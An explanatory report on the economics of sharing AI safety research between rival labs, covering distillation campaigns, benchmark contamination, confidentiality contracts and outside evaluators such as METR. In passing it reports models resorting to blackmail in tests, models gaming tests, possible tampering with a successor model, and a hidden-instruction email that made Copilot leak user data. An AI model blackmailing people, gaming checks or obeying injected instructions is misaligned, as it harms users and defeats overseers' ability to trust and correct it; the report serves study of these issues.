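Arrow's argument also shows why keeping such information secret is wasteful. Passing it on costs very little, so society gains most when everyone can use it for free. But firms then have little financial reason to produce it.

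### Safety research that makes models more capable

Some safety methods also make models more capable, which makes the methods more valuable to a competitor. This side effect is called a capability externality. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

RLHF starts with people comparing pairs of answers and choosing the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score r. A common version sets the scores so that

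probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ again gives a probability. The main model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Researchers meant RLHF to bring models closer to what people want, but it also helped turn systems that continued a piece of text into assistants that follow instructions. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, this made chatbots possible, and chatbots brought labs profits and led to more capabilities research. The post calls the overall effect hard to judge and cites a 2023 review by Paul Christiano, one of the method's pioneers, for the difficulties involved.

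In the sharing game, a capability externality makes a lab lose more by sharing, because its competitor gets a better product as well as a safer one. If that loss rises from 5 to 7 while each method is still worth 3 to each lab, two labs that both share get 6 − 7 = −1 each, so both would do better if neither shared. The externality may also reduce the safety benefit if more capable models bring new dangers sooner.

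Other safety research besides RLHF can also improve a lab's products. A method that stops a model from gaming its tests also makes the model more useful to customers, and interpretability research might reveal ways to make a model more efficient. A reader of the LessWrong post thought scalable oversight was useful enough for capabilities that labs probably wouldn't want to publish it by default. Scalable oversight tries to help people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check directly, and the reader considered it a large part of the labs' safety research.

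A lab may therefore have a good reason to keep a method secret. But a lab that wants to keep an advantage can also conveniently claim that the method could speed up dangerous AI, and according to the post, a lab may withhold such work to use the capability gain itself. Outsiders would have trouble telling the two motives apart without seeing the method.

### When competitors share anyway

Competing firms do sometimes share valuable secrets. In the 1980s, von Hippel interviewed managers at American steel minimills, which make steel by melting scrap, for *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988). He chose the four largest firms and six others at random, and all ten said they routinely traded technical know-how with other firms, sometimes including direct competitors. Some trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Von Hippel added an eleventh firm,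 Quanex, because other firms described it as unusual, and it did not trade know-how.

These firms traded their know-how rather than giving it away. An engineer with a problem would call someone at another firm and, if helped, owed a favour in return. Chaparral, one of the largest firms, let competitors into its plant only if they let Chaparral into theirs. Such trading partly avoids Arrow's paradox, because each favour is small and the recipient can try the advice at once and decide whether its source is worth helping in future.

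Von Hippel used a simple model to explain when such trading pays. Let R be what a firm earns from a piece of know-how when its trading partner has it too, and let ΔR be the extra amount it earns by keeping the know-how to itself. Two firms start with one piece each. If they trade, each earns 2R. If they don't, each earns R + ΔR. A firm that takes without giving earns 2R + ΔR, and the firm it cheats earns R. So trading is better for both when

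R > ΔR.

This is another prisoner's dilemma. By the same calculation as in the sharing game, firms can keep trading if δ ≥ ΔR/R, assuming cheating is discovered after one round. If exclusive possession adds only a tenth to the value of the know-how, even very impatient firms can keep trading.

Most of the know-how the firms traded was useful but not vital, and a competent engineer could have worked it out with enough time and money. Von Hippel found that engineers shared less when more was at stake. Aerospace engineers said they shared freely in normal times, stopped when their firms were about to compete for an important government contract, and started again once it had been awarded. He also argued that it may never be in a firm's interest to trade know-how that gives it a major advantage and that others can't easily reproduce.

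AI labs probably have both safety know-how that they would trade and know-how that they would keep secret. A fix for a faulty automatic grader resembles the minimills' small improvements, because a competitor could develop its own. A new training method that makes models both safer and more capable looks more like the secrets that firms never trade. The months before a major release may resemble the run-up to an aerospace contract, which would fit with Anthropic and OpenAI's choice in 2025 to test models that were already on the market.

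Reputation gives labs another reason to share safety work, but also a reason to withhold it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined generative AI research from 2020 to March 2025 and found that company research had an outsized influence, measured by total citations, especially on safety and reliability. Publishing such work can help a lab attract researchers and show that it takes safety seriously. But a lab that wants business customers to see it as the only safe choice loses that advantage if its competitors adopt the same methods.

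Publishing bad news can also damage a lab's reputation. A reader of *On closed-door AI safety research* complained that news articles had vilified Claude after Anthropic published tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail. Another reader replied that Anthropic had presented some of Claude's controversial behaviour as a feature, though others disputed this. OpenAI's models also attempted blackmail in the 2025 exchange of tests, so the first lab to report a common fault may take most of the blame for it.

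Potentially the strongest reason for labs to share safety work is that one lab's accident could harm the others. Von Hippel mentions chemical companies that shared information on the hazards of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, as a case where spreading proprietary knowledge can benefit an industry. But an accident does not always hurt competitors much. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes the ignition-switch fault that led General Motors to recall 2.5 million vehicles, forfeit $900 million to the United States and pay $625 million in compensation. Costs like these fall on the company responsible, and its competitors may even gain customers. For labs, the argument for sharing is strongest when an accident could cause widespread harm or bring strict rules on the whole industry.

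Makers of driverless cars face a similar choice, and they mostly withhold their crash data. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 employees who work with records of crashes and near-crashes. Sharing these records could make all driverless cars safer, and tools for sharing them already exist. Yet the companies rarely disclose more than the law requires, and most datasets they share show everyday driving.

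The interviewees gave two main reasons for not sharing: the records are expensive to prepare and can reveal how a company builds its models, and employees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Sharing could be politically difficult even within a company. Twelve interviews can't show how common these views are, but they suggest that companies would not share more just because they had better tools. An AI lab's incident records could pose the same problem, since a detailed account of a failure may reveal how the lab trains and monitors its models.

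### What labs publish and what they keep

Published safety research has grown quickly. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted safety papers at a set of AI conferences and found 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The number more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. These figures include papers from universities and other authors as well as labs, and they don't measure unpublished work. A lab could publish more each year while keeping a growing share of its research private.

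Many AI companies publish very little research of any kind. A July 2026 preprint, described in an article quoted by the blog Roughly Daily, looked at private AI companies worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never played a leading role in a scientific paper or preprint, and together these companies accounted for about one in 1,000 AI papers published in 2025. The count covers all research and includes many companies that don't build frontier models, so it is weak evidence about safety work at the leading labs.

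Most of the evidence from inside the leading labs comes from individuals, and *On closed-door AI safety research* collects several of their accounts. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there were developing safety systems but that "most of the work which is done isn't published". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said the company does publish most of its research relevant to existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. These accounts can all be true, because they concern different kinds of work and different teams.

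The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required researchers to convince several members of staff before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. This caution fits the incentives in the sharing game, although the policy covered more than safety research.

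Two Anthropic researchers told the post's author about a more open approach. One said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said more recently that researchers were "generally very free to publish" but weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. Even if Anthropic follows this policy consistently, its competitors may not do the same. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, argued in a letter to former colleagues that the company's example may have little effect on other labs without trust and communication between them, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

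Labs also leave safety work unpublished for reasons other than competition. Writing a good paper takes time, and many useful improvements are too small or too specific to one company's systems to seem worth publishing. Publishing the details of a successful attack on a released model could also help criminals. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that ordinary reasons like these probably account for most unpublished safety work, though it offers this explanation with much less confidence than its claim that labs keep some research private.

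Information about real-world failures remains especially scarce. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that tracks what companies disclose, found in its review of 2025–2026 that the leading companies had made significant progress in sharing data on how people use AI, but the rest of the field had made only limited progress. The public still did not know how common harms and serious incidents were. Labs may be sharing more of this information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, but Felstead notes that very few details of that arrangement are public. The arrangement does not appear to require members to share the alignment or control methods that would address the problems they report.

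## What can leak when an outsider tests or inspects a model?

Even a lab that wants to do safety research with a competitor has to consider what the competitor could learn or copy, because neither lab can undo a leak. When Lab B tests Lab A's model, B could copy the model or learn enough to rebuild it, and A could copy B's tests.

### What the model's owner could lose

Hurel and colleagues, who ran a taskforce at RUSI on outside access to closed models, divide the risks to a model's owner into seven categories. The most obvious is model theft, in which someone gets a working copy by stealing the weights or distilling the model from its outputs.

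In capability reconstruction, an outsider learns enough about the training methods and data to build a similar model. Hurel and colleagues give the example of a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software Google uses to train its models. The public details of the case don't show whether anyone rebuilt a Google model.

Outsiders can also reconstruct part of a model from its outputs, as Nicholas Carlini and other researchers showed in 2024. Before a language model picks its next word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score. It calculates this long list of scores, z, from a much shorter list of activations, h, using a fixed table of weights, W:

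z = W h.

If h contains d numbers, the lists of scores contain at most d independent patterns, however many prompts the outsider sends. Someone who collects more than d lists can count the patterns to learn d, the width of the model's final layer, which many companies keep secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testers have a good reason to want these scores, or the probabilities that come from them, because they then need far fewer repeated runs to get a precise result.

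A partner who can change the weights could sabotage the model, for example by removing its safety training or adding a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. Hurel and colleagues call this model manipulation. It affects everyone who later uses that version, so it is safer for the owner to let partners alter only a copy and to delete that copy afterwards. In a safety bypass, someone gets past the safeguards without changing the weights, by finding a prompt that works or by hiding instructions in a document that the model will read. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a user's private data.

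The other three categories, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence, are familiar from ordinary computer security. Accidental exposure results from mistakes and poor protection. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, later appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In a credential compromise, an attacker steals a legitimate user's passwords or digital keys. In August 2025 Google reported that thieves had taken such keys from a chatbot called Drift and used them to copy large amounts of data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts.

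Access persistence means a tester's access continues after the work ends, so someone could misuse it. Hurel and colleagues illustrate this with a contractor that left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to anyone. The case is at least as good an example of accidental exposure, and there was no sign that anyone had misused the folder.

Of these examples, only the LLaMA leak began with a company giving outsiders a model for research. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples do not necessarily come from outside evaluations and that some of the threats are hypothetical.

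They also rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. Their summary lists six types of access, although the matrix itself has eight rows. A high rating means that the attack would be much harder without this access. A medium rating means that the access helps substantially, and a low rating means that it helps only indirectly. Three of the ratings show how this works:

- Sending prompts to a model has a medium rating for model theft, because it allows distillation.
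- Reading a model's internals has a high rating for model theft, because the outsider could copy the weights.
- Seeing the training data has a high rating for capability reconstruction, because the data and the methods behind it amount to a blueprint.

The ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall.

These ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025, and then asked participants and other specialists to review drafts. The workshops included staff from frontier labs, and Google supported the project. Labs probably know more than anyone about attacks on their models, but they also benefit if others consider access dangerous. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative" and expect to revise them as more evidence comes in. They recommend matching the protection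 to the type of test, and do not conclude that labs should refuse access.

### How distillation works

A lab that wants to distil a competitor's model first writes many prompts about the skill it wants to copy, such as fixing faulty code. It sends them to the competitor's model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It then throws out the bad ones, such as code that doesn't run, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest. For each answer, training reduces the quantity

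L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the word at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gave to that word after seeing the ones before it. If the student gave the teacher's word a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.3 to L. At a probability of 0.9, it adds only about 0.1. The student therefore becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

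Distillation requires only the teacher's outputs, but deeper access makes each exchange more useful. If the distiller can see probabilities, the student can learn that the teacher assigned 70% to one word and 25% to another, rather than only which word it chose. If the distiller can see the teacher's written reasoning, the student can learn to imitate the steps as well as the answer. The distiller can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers and use the grades for further training.

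Labs also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

### What labs have reported about distillation

In January 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have used its models in this way. Hurel and colleagues note that the allegation concerned abuse of OpenAI's ordinary API, not a break-in. OpenAI went further in a February 2026 memorandum to a committee of the US House of Representatives, which said that DeepSeek had used distillation to free-ride on American models, according to Asia Times.

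Anthropic published the first detailed figures later that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The report describes campaigns by three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, that together made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs used resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation prompts with other customers' requests. Anthropic said it had identified the labs from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

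In September 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger campaign, which it attributed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. WDEZ, an American radio station, reported that the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent. The table gives Anthropic's figures for both announcements.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What it tried to copy, according to Anthropic |
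|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning; Claude's ability to grade answers |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Use of software tools; coding; image analysis |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding; use of software tools |
| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | More than 151 million | Abilities to improve its Qwen models |

In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six companies, the four in the table plus StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024 (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the value of data from American models.

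Some details of the agencies' account are doubtful. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1's release to early 2025. But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. DeepSeek could have used it for later versions of its models, but not for the original R1.

The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A count of exchanges shows how much data a company collected, but not how much its model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to China's wider AI industry.

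At the end of September, OpenAI reported a campaign aimed at its models' hidden reasoning, which it keeps from customers partly because the reasoning could help others copy the models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated the models through prompts and did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database. OpenAI linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) observes in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

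China's commerce ministry rejected the US agencies' accusations as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes the ministry's spokesperson as calling distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. The spokesperson accused the United States of a double standard and of trying to suppress competition.

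The charge of a double standard has some support. Asia Times reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, trained its Inkling model partly on data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which critics consider a clear case of distillation. But Thinking Machines disclosed this at launch, while Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts and breaches of its terms.

Courts have not settled when distillation is unlawful. In Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), a Chinese intellectual property specialist said that American companies had lobbied the government instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation.

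A safety test usually involves far fewer exchanges than these campaigns. OpenAI's scheming tests of Claude in 2025 used 1,300 runs for each version of the model. The smallest campaign in the table had more than 100 times as many exchanges as each version had runs. A competitor could not copy much of a model from a test of that size, but it could learn a good deal about the model's strengths and weaknesses.

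But testers often need things that ordinary customers don't get, such as unedited reasoning and versions that don't refuse requests, and these make each exchange more useful to a distiller. Some distillers have also exploited access meant for researchers. Anthropic lists security research programmes, education accounts and start-up accounts among the routes that people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. It now checks applicants for all three more strictly, which probably slows access for honest researchers too.

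### What the tester could lose

Lab B's main worry is benchmark contamination. Its test questions could get into Lab A's training data by accident if A's servers store them and someone later adds the stored text to a training set. A can also contaminate the benchmark indirectly by using the questions to generate similar ones for training.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a model can answer a share a of all questions of a certain kind, has memorised the answers to a share c of the test, and gets every memorised question right. Its score will be

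c + (1 − c)a.

Suppose a model would pass 60% of a test's questions without having seen them. If it has trained on 25% of the questions and passes all of those, it scores 70%. In a safety test, this makes the model look safer than it is. A model that has trained on a quarter of the test's harmful requests may refuse those and still answer similar requests it has not seen.

Trask and colleagues cite several studies of test questions leaking into training data. Xu and co-authors found strong evidence of this in 2024 for about half of the 31 models they examined. In 2026 Schaeffer and co-authors showed that such contamination raises scores, and that the effect grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model. This suggests that scores may be least reliable for the largest models, which safety researchers often most want to test. But neither study shows that the questions leaked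 through a tester's use of an API, since models can also be trained on questions from the public web.

Even if every question stays secret, a lab can still get a misleading score by testing repeatedly and choosing which result to publish. Singh and co-authors reported in 2025 that one frontier lab had tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers, and then published the one with the highest score. If all 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points, the best score would still be about 10 points too high on average.

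The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, keep more than one test set to protect their questions. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the benchmark's creators tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set, which they do not publish but accept could leak when it passes through a company's API. They kept their fully private set away from o3, which protects the best questions but means that nobody has tested the model on them.

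Knowing how a test works can be enough to cheat on it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the cars' software detected the official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and reduced the emission controls at all other times. An AI company usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout, so it would not need software to detect one.

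The scoring rule can be just as revealing. If a lab knows that the tester will measure only the share of dangerous requests a filter catches, it can get a perfect score by submitting a useless filter that blocks every request.

Tests of dangerous skills carry a further risk because their contents can help an attacker. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government AI institutes, explains that tests for weapons or cyberattacks may need detailed questions and correct answers. A leaked answer key could help someone build a weapon, and a model trained on it could learn the knowledge the test was meant to detect. Some of the material that governments would share with each other is also classified.

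The institutes suggest that testers describe how they built and checked such a dataset, and perhaps give artificial examples, without releasing the contents. They treat records of successful jailbreaks differently. Publishing these would give criminals instructions, but a tester may still have to share the full details with the model's developer, who needs them to fix the weakness.

### Why neither side can safely go first

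Bucknall and colleagues call the dual confidentiality problem "mutual privacy" and define it with sets. Let P be the information that a party wants to keep private and R the information that it requires from the other side. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, the problem exists when

P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅.

The evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide, and the owner needs something the evaluator wants to hide. If only one of them were hiding something, that party could solve the problem by being more open, but here both would have to be.

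Testing a model can expose the evaluator's questions to the model's owner. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the owner may not care about the questions themselves, but does want to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed tests and protecting the model properly. The simplest way to check is to watch everything the evaluator does, which also reveals the questions.

Suppose Lab A gives a competitor, Lab B, a copy of its model's weights. B can then run its deception tests on its own computers, where A can't see the questions. But B could also study the model, use it or lose it to a thief, and A can't be sure of getting every copy back.

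If the outside tester sends the developer its questions and scoring rules, the developer can run the tests without letting the model leave its servers. But the developer can then train the model on the questions, or test an unusually cautious version and sell a different one. The tester has no good way to check which version produced the score or whether it had trained on the questions.

If lab A hands over its model's weights at the same moment that lab B hands over its tests, both labs are exposed. Testing through A's API partly exposes each lab. A sees B's questions, while B sees only the model's outputs and can't use its probe.

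B could try to limit the damage by sending only some of its questions. Suppose it has 1,000 and uses 500 of them on A's model this year. Next year it tests a new version on all 1,000, and the model gets 95% on the old questions and 75% on the new ones. If the two halves were equally difficult, chance could hardly explain the gap, so B would have good evidence of contamination. But to get that evidence, B had to show A the other 500 questions, so it can no longer rely on any of the 1,000.

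A contract could forbid each side from misusing what it sees. A more technical approach is to run the test inside a secure enclave.

### Are the secrets as valuable as their owners say?

Companies sometimes use secrecy to avoid the scrutiny that an outside test is supposed to provide. Bucknall and colleagues note that a developer may keep its training data private to protect itself from copyright claims or to hide that it has mishandled data. It may also prefer not to say exactly which version of a model an evaluator tested, so that it can give evaluators a cautious version and customers a more useful one.

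Claims about distillation can also serve the interests of the company making them. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the companies it accuses. Anthropic holds most of the evidence for its figures, and outsiders can't easily check it, though Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't make the figures false.

The record of outside testing is weak evidence for or against trusting evaluators. Apart from the LLaMA case, Hurel and colleagues cite no leak that began with access for research. But labs have rarely given outsiders enough access for a serious leak to be possible, so the lack of leaks may only show how cautious labs have been. Trask and colleagues, for example, know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark.

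Some secrets seem easier to share than others. An owner could label each version of a model with an arbitrary code, so that people could check whether the version on sale is the one the evaluator tested. The code would reveal nothing about the model's design. Bucknall and colleagues also think that labs could share next-word probabilities if a legal agreement banned their misuse. Someone could try to use these probabilities to work out the width of the model's final layer, but that is worth much less than the model's weights, and the attempt might be visible in the pattern of requests.

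Testers can overstate their need for secrecy as well. Outsiders can't judge the quality of a test they can't see. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI's staff caught their automatic grader's mistakes by reading the transcripts. A model owner who receives only a final score can't catch such mistakes. For this reason, the AAIMES Network recommends openness by default, with exceptions for dangerous material and for questions that could contaminate training data. It also admits that evaluators disagree about how much of a test to hold back.

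Secrecy can make a test less effective even when the owner is honest. METR, then part of an organisation called ARC, tested one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic later said it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that owners often know best how to test their own models, but point out that an owner who helps design a test also gains influence over its result. They suggest giving the evaluator more access and information instead, even if it then spends time rediscovering what the owner already knows. They also propose that an independent body could approve evaluators, which would give the public some reason to trust the quality of a test it can't read.

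## Why do confidentiality contracts and outside evaluators not solve the problem?

Companies that can't safely disclose information first usually turn to a confidentiality contract. The contract deters people by making a breach expensive, but it can't stop them from copying a file or remembering an idea. For the deterrent to work, the owner of the secret must be able to discover the breach, prove it in court and obtain a remedy that makes up for the harm. Courts mainly offer damages (money to cover the loss) and injunctions (orders to do something or stop doing it).

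Suppose a lab would gain G by breaking its promise. The owner discovers the breach with probability d and, having discovered it, proves it with probability q. The court then awards damages D. Leaving aside legal fees and reputation, the breach doesn't pay if

d × q × D > G.

In a hypothetical case, misusing a training method might save the lab $100 million, with a 30% chance of discovery and, if discovered, a 50% chance of proof. Damages would have to exceed about $667 million to deter the lab. But damages for breach of contract generally compensate the owner rather than punish the other side. If the court puts the owner's loss at $100 million, the lab's expected payment is only $15 million. The two sides could agree on a larger sum in advance, but American and English courts can refuse to enforce a sum that works as a penalty.

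### Weights, methods and test sets

Contracts protect model weights better than they protect ideas, because a court can identify a copied file. The owner can also give each recipient a slightly different copy, so that a leaked file can be traced to its source. But the owner has little chance of noticing if a partner runs a stolen copy on its own servers. If the copy becomes public, the owner will notice but may have no useful remedy. A court can order the recipient to delete its files, but it can't recover copies from thousands of strangers, such as the people who downloaded Meta's LLaMA model from BitTorrent. A small non-profit evaluator also couldn't pay for the loss of a frontier model, so the threat of very large damages adds little protection.

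A confidentiality contract is hard to enforce when the secret is a training method that someone remembers. Suppose an engineer from Lab B learns during a joint project how Lab A stopped its model from lying about failed tasks. A year later, B releases a more honest model. A can see the improvement but not how B achieved it, and B may have found the method itself, read about it or hired someone who knew it. To prove a breach, A would need B's internal records. It would also have to disclose its own method to more people, in enough detail for a court to compare the two. An injunction can stop B from using a document, but it can't make the engineer forget what was in it, and the engineer may not even know where the idea came from. Trade-secret law can add remedies, but A would still have to prove that B took the method.

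With test questions, the evaluator needs protection, because the lab being tested could train on them. Lab B can compare A's scores on old and new questions. It can also put a "canary" in its test files, a random string that should appear nowhere else. If A's model can complete the string, it has probably trained on the files. However, a lab that means to cheat can delete the canary or reword the questions, and an honest lab may have trained on them by accident. Only A's training records would show what happened.

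Even if B won, damages would mostly cover the cost of writing a new test. The greater harm would fall on people who relied on a misleading safety score, and they have no contract with A. A court could order A to delete its stored copies of the questions, but training on them would already have changed the model's weights. Retraining the model might cost far more than the test was worth, so a court might well decline to order it. The draft contract between OpenAI and Anthropic included a promise not to keep data, which would have had the same weakness.

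A company that offers its model through an API can cut off access, as Anthropic did to OpenAI in 2025. This is faster than a lawsuit and limits further losses, but the other side keeps what it has already learned.

### Where contracts do work

Contracts work much better when the material is limited, only a few identifiable people see it, and both parties answer to the same courts. Hospital group C could give Lab A 500 incident records on one locked-down computer and let eight named engineers read them. The computer would log who opened each record. C could also add a few invented patients, as owners of mailing lists add false names to catch people who copy the lists. If an invented patient turned up in another dataset, C would have good evidence of where that data came from.

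C could also estimate its loss, which would include the cost of informing patients and any fine from a regulator. Damages wouldn't restore the patients' privacy, but they could deter A from misusing the records. If A stood to gain $1 million from misuse, with a 90% chance of discovery and an 80% chance of proof, damages of about $1.4 million would be enough.

Companies can make these conditions easier to meet by using a clean team. Businesses planning a merger often use one to study each other's prices and customers before the deal is complete. The team might consist of outside consultants and employees who aren't involved in sales or pricing. Lawyers check the team's conclusions before anyone else sees them, and members may have to stay out of certain jobs for a while afterwards. The main benefit is that the people who could use a secret in a competing product never learn it. If something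 does leak, the secret's owner has a short list of people to question.

For AI labs, a clean team could read transcripts from A's model, compare them with B's test results and report that the model lies under certain kinds of pressure. The team would be less useful for alignment research, where the aim is to change how a model learns. The engineers who train A's model can't apply B's method unless somebody explains it to them, which would reveal B's secret to A. The team also needs experts on frontier models, whom the labs most want working on their own products. Even a carefully worded conclusion can give a competitor a useful hint.

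### What outside evaluators do

Two labs could instead have an independent evaluator run Lab B's deception tests on Lab A's model, so that B never sees the model. To keep A from seeing the test questions, the evaluator would have to run the model on a computer that A can't monitor. The evaluator would then hold both labs' secrets, and each lab would have to trust the evaluator as much as it would otherwise have to trust the other lab.

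The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, describes three purposes for outside assessments: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In a confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. The assessor may rerun important tests or review whether a test measures what it is supposed to. A test of knowledge about pathogens, for example, might show only that a model knows general microbiology. They may also check whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusion that a model is safe. All these checks have gaps. Rerunning a test properly requires a nearly identical model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the developer may not want to share. Reviewing documents shows how the developer intended its safeguards to work, but not how they perform under pressure.

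Robustness assessments use the outsider's own methods. METR has tasks that measure how well models do research by themselves, and Apollo Research has techniques for detecting scheming. Other testers try to break a model's safeguards as criminals might. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work of this kind on GPT-5, covering scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks, among other risks. Supplementation is closer to ordinary contracting, because the developer brings in people with knowledge it lacks, such as biosecurity specialists, to design tests for its own use.

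Of these, robustness assessments come closest to joint safety research between A and B, because they apply one party's tests to another party's model. But the Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need and protecting the model's weights and training data. The Forum represents companies that benefit from limited scrutiny, though they are also genuinely concerned about leaks.

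Apollo Research has argued for much deeper access. In the past, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testing the model alone doesn't cover. Such arguments helped to popularise embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to that of its staff.

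### What an intermediary needs

An evaluator can't take the place of trust between two labs unless both consider it independent. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it financially. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this is not enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

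Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The social ties don't show that METR has softened any of its findings, but they could worry a competitor of Anthropic's that was considering sharing its own secrets with METR. Anthropic's power to end the arrangement is a problem however honest METR is.

An intermediary must also be at least as secure as the labs it works with, because an organisation that holds several labs' secrets is a more attractive target than one that holds a single lab's. In a security update, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes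 that nobody got sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses.

An evaluator that depends on fees from labs has a reason to please them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest assessment so far but received free use of Anthropic's models. An evaluator that refuses fees protects its independence but must rely on other funders, which may limit how many people it can hire. The Frontier Model Forum lists sustainable funding among the field's unsolved problems. Anthropic has promised to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with money.

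### The right to publish

An evaluator that can't publish may still help the lab it assesses, but other labs and the public learn nothing. METR's agreements with Anthropic show how much the terms can vary. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It also had ten business days of API access. METR drafted the summary, but Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text.

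METR accepted similarly restrictive terms when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. But they had seen only the internal report, so the review contained relatively little that Anthropic might have wanted to hide.

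A later assessment involved much more sensitive material. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

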